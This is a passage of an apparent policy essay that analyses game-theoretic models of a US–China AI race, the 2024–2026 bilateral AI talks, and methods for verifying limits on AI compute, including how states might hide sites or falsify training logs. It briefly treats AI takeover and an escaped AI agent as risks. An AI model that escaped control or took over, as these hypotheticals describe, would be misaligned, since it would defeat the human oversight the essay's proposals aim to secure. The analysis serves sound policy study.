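Two thresholds in the paper's appendix cover the general case. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. The state should pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least

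(*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if *C* is at least

(0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, and these formulas show where each occurs. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values of *C* are:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Trust decides | Leader pauses, other races | Both pause |
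|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The weaker state is usually the obstacle to restraint, because it has more to gain by speeding up. In the last row, racing against a paused leader raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader pauses anyway, because it still wins 62% of the time and would add to the danger by racing. An American official who believed this model and thought the US lead was large would have a selfish reason to pause without an agreement, at least for some values of *C*. But the model does not specify how many months of lead correspond to an 88% chance of winning.

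### Doubts about the 15% and the two choices

Roussel and colleagues' 15% is a judgement somewhere in the middle of the available estimates. They call it evidence-based, but no survey covered the extra danger of racing. They cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and an older one with a 31% estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome. They also note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. Gan, whose main example assumes 75% for a full-speed takeoff, cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

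In the model, this number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If racing is less dangerous, it automatically helps less. Separating the two makes a large difference, as the table shows for two equal states:

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
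| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk, with a smaller gain in speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% risk, with the original gain in speed | 6.8 | 32.1 |

The last row is the hardest case for a moratorium. If racing brought a large gain in speed at a 5% risk, trust could help only if disaster were at least about seven times as bad as a safe win is good. Someone who takes disaster to mean extinction may still find that ratio easy to accept.

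A choice between only pausing and racing leaves out the levels of precaution in between. In the example with *C* = 3, two equal states can both pause. But if one of them could take a 2% risk instead of 15%, it would win 55% of the time and get 0.506, slightly more than the 0.5 it gets by pausing. Its rival could do the same. If both could choose any level of precaution, they would settle only when each accepted a 20% risk. Full restraint is then stable only when *C* is at least 4, compared with 1.6 when states can only pause or race.

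Roussel and colleagues accept that a third option could change the results, but defend using only two because government policy is coarse. That defence is fair if both states can tell a full pause from a slightly relaxed one. Otherwise, small exceptions could gradually undo a pause that looks stable in theory.

A "pause" in this model also differs from a real moratorium, because one of the states always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause, and a state that paused can win with no risk. So the model compares careful development with careless development. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but since one state always wins, σ works more like luck, which generally made races safer in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues too. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a presentation of the argument for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU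 Leuven, leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today.

### Keeping pace with safety

Governments and companies can change how fast they develop AI many times, and Fudenberg and Koh model this choice for two companies. Each can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety, and the danger may grow as the gap widens.

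A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows. The result depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it would be to race from a point level with safety. "Pacing" means slowing down so that safety can keep up:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
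| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9.

The limits differ because a company loses less by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. A company that slows down alone loses α from its own slower growth. If its rival slows down too, the rival's growth hurts it less, so its net loss is only α − β. In one of the paper's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leading company that slows down for a while against a rival that never does would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits, compared with 0.3448 if it raced. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both companies racing when both would prefer to slow down together.

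Even when pacing would be stable once begun, companies may never begin it. If their AI development is already too far ahead of safety work, waiting for that work to catch up would take so long that they race instead. Restraint is easier to begin early, while the gap is small.

Hidden work makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a company's new systems stay secret and earn nothing until it releases them after a fixed delay. A company that cheats can build up a lead during the delay, and its rival can't take that lead away afterwards. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. At hazards below 0.5, pacing fails however short the delay, and above 1 it can survive any delay.

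One feature of the model calls for caution in extending these results to the United States and China, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest might be possible. A leader that paces lets its rival race until the two are level, and then they advance together. A company might accept this for the sake of future profits, but it is hard to imagine many American officials doing so, especially those who want a lead over China for its own sake.

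### Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma

An agreement between countries need not take away the leader's advantage. In Gan's model of verified restraint, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Each would gain by cheating if nobody noticed, so Gan still models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma and asks what could make a selfish country comply.

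In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it starts racing again, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as from pausing. Surveillance can therefore remove the incentive to cheat without being nearly perfect, but at that threshold an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time, which a government that feared permanent defeat might find intolerable.

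Monitoring also has to detect cheating early enough. In Gan's model, the weaker country starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If the weaker country started cheating after a year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

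In the example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the reason for the deadline doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it is a problem for any plan that freezes AI models while data centers keep growing.

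A joint pause could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80% if both race and 27% if both first pause for 12 months. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance is 29%, so the leader gets almost all the benefit of a 12-month joint pause by acting alone. The leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

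These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes its system. If the other country also finishes its system, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. A leading country that stopped only to make its own system safe might therefore gain very little.

### When governments disagree about the danger

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may be very different from the real danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks the same way, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out differing perceptions. But two governments that read the same evidence differently can fail to cooperate even if one is badly frightened.

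A race can start even if only one government is optimistic about the risk. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat −1, mutual restraint 0 and disaster −9. Washington thinks that racing carries a 5% risk of disaster, and Beijing thinks the risk is 20%. Racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, to Washington, so it races. Beijing would much prefer that neither country raced. But once Washington does, Beijing has to choose between racing too, which it values at −1.8, and being left behind, which it values at −2.6. So it races as well, although it believes that the race is a terrible mistake.

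Now suppose that both governments think the risk is 20%, but each sees only a 30% chance that the other shares its fears. Each needs at least a 44% chance that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, so both race. They agree about the danger but fail to stop because neither knows that they agree. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows what the other believes and knows that the other knows it too.

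Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived danger of AI is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls, President Biden's order on AI safety and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration that November. This is good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but weaker evidence that the people who would order a pause see more danger. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but that doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

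More evidence that AI could escape control won't necessarily bring the two governments closer to a pause, because the same evidence may suggest that the first country to have such AI would dominate the others. Katzke and Futerman are right that the two conclusions tend to go together, but a government could easily believe that AI would bring dominance and doubt that it could escape control.

Each side also has a motive to exaggerate the dangers of AI. A country that is behind would benefit if its rival paused over safety concerns, so American officials may suspect that Chinese warnings are a tactic. Chinese officials have similar grounds for suspicion when American companies describe superintelligence as a danger to humanity while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it.

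## Talks, agreements and the problem of checking them

A state that is willing to limit its AI development if its rival does the same needs some reason to believe that the rival will do so. Talks can give it a little confidence, and inspections could give it much more. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. They had not agreed to limit AI development, so there were no limits for inspectors to verify.

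### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. President Biden and President Xi reached the first understanding in Lima that November, when both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't define human control or provide a way to check it, and no government is likely to let a rival examine its launch systems. But the promise needs little enforcement, because a government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war.

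Talks resumed in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

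At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
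| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. The difference is harmless as long as both names cover the same thing. Neither government defined what counts as an incident, which is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

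*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by Yuyuan Tantian that cites people close to the negotiations, lists what the channel still needs. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report.

Even a vague channel could be useful. A quick call might persuade Beijing that a break-in by an escaped American AI agent wasn't sabotage. But a call only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).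 That promise may matter as much as the AI channel.

### The November meeting

On November 10 Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

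The leaders met on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would be much broader than the Lima understanding, which covers only nuclear weapons.

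The Chinese account is more cautious. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update could let a drone attack without the human approval it previously required.

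It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On November 24, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the next round as planned for that month. If a separate session took place, neither government seems to have publicised it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

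Neither summit produced a commitment to slow AI development, limits on chips or training, or inspection rights. Abiri notes that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The US government is wary of going much further. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

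### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up with AI capabilities. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

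Trump replied that a slowdown would help China catch up. Amodei accepted part of this objection, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

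The objection is strong against a long American slowdown that China doesn't match, because the American lead in public models is only about three to eight months. It is much weaker against the letter, because building better ways to check an agreement wouldn't slow any American company. These tools would also help the United States find out whether China was keeping its side of an agreement, and a government that distrusts China has more reason to want them.

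Other critics warn that government limits could mainly protect the leading companies. The suspicion is reasonable when those companies are asking for the limits. Setting the same cap on capability for every company would partly address this concern, as long as smaller competitors were allowed to catch up.

### What an agreement could limit

Nobody has a reliable meter for how dangerous an AI model is. Most proposals therefore limit the computing power used to make it, at one of three points:

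- **Chips.** Governments could record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and track who owns it. Only a few companies can make these chips, which makes this the easiest point at which to count them.
- **Data centers.** Countries could declare every site above a certain size, cap the total, or keep some sites closed.
- **Training runs.** Countries could ban runs above a certain number of calculations, or require a safety review first. This is the limit closest to the danger, but also the hardest to check.

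Suppose two countries ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A site with 100,000 of them could reach the limit in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 would need about nine and a half months, and one with 1,000 nearly eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small sites at first, as long as their owners couldn't combine them.

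However, developers no longer train a model in one long run. After the first stage, they improve it through reinforcement learning, in which many copies of the model attempt tasks and the developer rewards the successful attempts. From outside, this can look much like a company serving its customers. A treaty that covered only the first stage of training would miss much of what makes new models capable.

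### What outsiders can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need. Some need none. A government can study satellite images, electricity use, customs records and payments, and listen to whistleblowers.

These methods are good at finding big sites. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, along with cooling equipment that is hard to hide. Measuring a site's computing capacity is harder. Cottier and Bye's upper estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times their lower one, and with that much uncertainty, a cap on the site's capacity would be almost impossible to enforce.

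Outside observation also reveals little about what the chips are doing. A satellite can show that a data center is busy, but not whether it is training a new model, running an existing one or forecasting the weather.

### Inspectors and devices on chips

Inspectors could count the chips in data centers and compare their serial numbers with factory records. They could seal unused machines and leave cameras behind, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also visit chip factories to help keep the records complete.

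To check what the chips are doing, inspectors would need more. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It would work roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a log of the training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
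4. The developer shows that the logged run would produce those fingerprints, and inspectors repeat parts of it to check.

Random checks can work well without covering the whole log. If a developer had falsified 1% of it, inspectors who repeated 300 randomly chosen parts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the developer had falsified only 0.1%, they would need to repeat about 3,000 parts for the same chance.

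The inspectors could also steal secrets. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek would hand its training data to a foreign government. One answer is to rerun the work on a small set of machines that both countries have examined and that can send out only a "yes" or "no". Both sides would have to trust those machines, so experts from each would check them for any flaws the other had planted.

Another approach is to install devices that limit data traffic between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in smaller groups. Such a device could therefore obstruct training while still allowing customers to use existing models. It would be less effective against reinforcement learning, much of which also runs in separate groups.

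Chips could also transmit information about themselves. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach a server. This might help catch smugglers, but a government that owns the chip can switch the software off or tamper with it. Preventing tampering by a determined state would probably require new hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture.

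New chips could provide most computing power fairly quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, today's chips would provide only a quarter of the total after 20 months, though that would still be far more than a secret project needed.

### Better algorithms and hidden sites

A fixed limit on computing power restricts developers less as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could then train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation model in about 36 days instead of nine and a half months.

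A treaty could lower the limit every year to compensate, but nobody would know exactly how far to lower it. Algorithms are ideas, and researchers can test many of them on a few chips. Governments could ban certain research, but then they would have to watch scientists instead of buildings. Countries could encourage whistleblowers and interview researchers, as inspectors sometimes do in nuclear programs. That would be more useful in the United States than in China, where a scientist who spoke to foreign inspectors would take a much bigger risk.

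Hidden sites are a more familiar problem. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, and its owner could put it underground or inside an existing industrial complex. Plenty of chips may already be missing from the records. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 AI chips, enough for this example site, and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

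*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, shows how strict a more secure system might have to be. It would require owners to declare any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and restrict some research. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that limit, so small undeclared clusters would be much less useful. But the rules would apply to university departments and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

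### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers think states could eventually use these layers to check compliance with rules for large-scale AI, but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

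The following ratings are rough, and they assume a government that is willing to spend heavily on cheating:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power use | Where large sites are, and roughly how big | In use now |
| Factory, sales and customs records | How many chips exist and who bought them | In use now, with large gaps |
| Site inspections and seals | How many chips a declared site has | Possible now if countries allow it |
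| Software that locates chips | Roughly where a cooperative owner's chips are | Available on some chips, but weak against a state |
| Devices on cables | Whether chips could be training a large model together | Needs development and testing |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a developer's log is honest | Plausible in principle, unproven at full scale |
| Secure reporting by chips | What each chip has been doing | Probably years away |

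Countries could check a cap on large, declared data centers fairly soon. They could not yet check with much confidence that nobody was training a banned model inside one, and they have no good way to check that nobody is improving algorithms.

Several weak methods of detecting cheating can add up to a strong one. If each of six methods had a 30% chance of catching a cheater, and they failed independently, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. That is well above the 32% at which cheating stops being worthwhile in Gan's main example. But the methods could fail together, for instance if the cheater had a secret site that appeared in no records and employed only trusted staff.

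Extra methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the six had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest country, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. If there were a 10% chance that the country was cheating, an alarm would be correct only about 27% of the time. A treaty should therefore require a closer inspection after a first alarm, not a punishment. If the country refused the inspection, its rival would have much better grounds for suspicion.

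### Who goes first

Countries that agree on what to limit and how to check it may still disagree about the order in which to take these steps. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and could inspect any country. Permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control and punishment was working.

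Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and deal with enforcement afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

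Each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a large bomb project and badly wanted it to succeed.

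The same disagreement could easily arise over AI. If inspections came first, China would have to show a stronger rival where its data centers were and how to disable them. If limits came first, American companies would have to stop while China might be continuing in secret. Declaring sites is more dangerous if either country takes the threat of sabotage seriously, because a rival could use the list to choose targets.

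Making concessions in small steps reduces the first risk. Suppose the United States can give up something worth 10 to China, and a working agreement is worth 3 to China in the long run. If the United States gives it all up at once, China gains more by taking it and cheating than by keeping the agreement. If the two countries exchange concessions in ten steps, China can gain only 1 by cheating at any step, and it would lose the agreement worth 3. This works only if most of the agreement's benefits come after the last step. Otherwise China would have little left to lose near the end, and both sides would know this from the beginning.

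The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles was carried out in stages. The two countries exchanged data about their missiles, inspectors checked the starting numbers, and the countries then destroyed 2,692 missiles over three years while inspectors watched. An AI agreement could similarly start with declarations and monitors in a few large data centers on each side, and impose limits only when both governments were satisfied that the monitors worked. But missiles did not become more dangerous during those three years, and if AI improves as quickly as its developers expect, the systems an agreement was supposed to prevent might already exist by the time all the stages are complete. This is the best reason to test the monitors before anyone has agreed to a limit.

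### A pact between two countries or a convention of all

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes an agreement centred on the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh group it with the work of Hendrycks and colleagues because both outline how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might keep the two countries cooperating.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a global convention instead. Governments would meet at the start of an intelligence explosion to write treaties on how to manage it, with a short pause in frontier development while they did so. The treaties could cover much more than safety, including how to share the benefits and prevent anyone from seizing power.

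An agreement between two countries would be quicker to negotiate than a global convention and would cover nearly all of the most capable AI, but it would also affect countries that had no say in it. A global convention would represent those countries more legitimately, and it could prevent companies from avoiding the rules by moving their chips to a country outside the agreement. But nearly 200 governments rarely agree quickly on anything difficult, and a pause that began before they had agreed on inspections would depend on whatever verification already existed.

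The two proposals also suit different kinds of limits. A threat against data centers can deter a country from building too many or using them openly for a banned project, because data centers are large and fixed in place. It does little to prevent the use of an algorithm that a spy has already copied. Treaties could govern research, security and the use of finished models, but only if members could detect and punish violations.

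Plan A is clearer about punishment, but its approach is frightening because a mistaken alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another's data centers. A convention would have to choose its own penalties and could begin with milder ones, such as cutting off a violator's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. That would hurt most countries badly, but it would hurt the United States less, and China less every year as it makes more of its own chips. A convention might therefore end up relying on the same threat as Plan A against the two countries that matter most, or on each country's freedom to resume development if the other cheated.

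The proposals could be combined. The United States and China could agree on limits and inspections first, then open the agreement to other countries. MacAskill's pause would be more credible if the two countries had already tested monitors in each other's data centers.

### China's proposals and the role of other states

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated that position and said China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

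In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. As announced, the body would mainly coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. These are real needs, and the proposal appeals to countries worried about American export rules. But China did not propose letting the body inspect data centers or limit frontier models, so it would do little to help either superpower learn what the other was doing.

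The Trump administration opposes anything that looks like a world regulator. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A UN body would also face the same veto problem as Baruch's plan. If the Security Council had to approve punishments, the United States and China could each block any against itself.

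The two governments can agree at the UN when the wording is general enough. In 2024 each supported a General Assembly resolution on AI led by the other. The UN has since created an independent scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. The panel could help when two governments read the same evidence differently, since each might trust an international group more than the other's experts, but it can't force anyone to stop.

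In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger (2026), head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, endorses a middle course, the proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Under this light framework, countries would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Shared definitions would fill an obvious gap in the new incident channel. But the compact seems much too light to support a pause, because a country afraid of falling behind would want inspections as well as definitions.

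Greminger thinks a common fear may be enough to bring rivals together, and points out that both China and the United States want to keep the most powerful models away from malicious groups. This may be the easiest subject for a first agreement, because neither country would fall behind the other by denying weapons to terrorists. But Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, so a rule against releasing dangerous weights would restrict China more than the United States.

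Smaller countries could help most with counting chips. Records from chip and memory makers in Taiwan and South Korea, and from equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan, could show roughly how many chips exist. Neither the United States nor China could easily alter all of these records. They would be less useful for chips that China makes itself, which inspectors would have to count inside China.

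Countries such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, which host data centers for foreign companies, could declare those sites and admit inspectors. Neutral countries could supply the inspectors and host the computers used to repeat parts of a training run. The Netherlands and South Korea have led international consultations on military AI, which produced declarations supporting human control. China did not endorse the 2024 Seoul declaration, so these efforts have had limited influence on one of the countries that matter most.

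None of these countries can make the United States and China agree to a limit, but they could build and test much of the inspection system at a few of their own data centers without waiting for either superpower to accept one.
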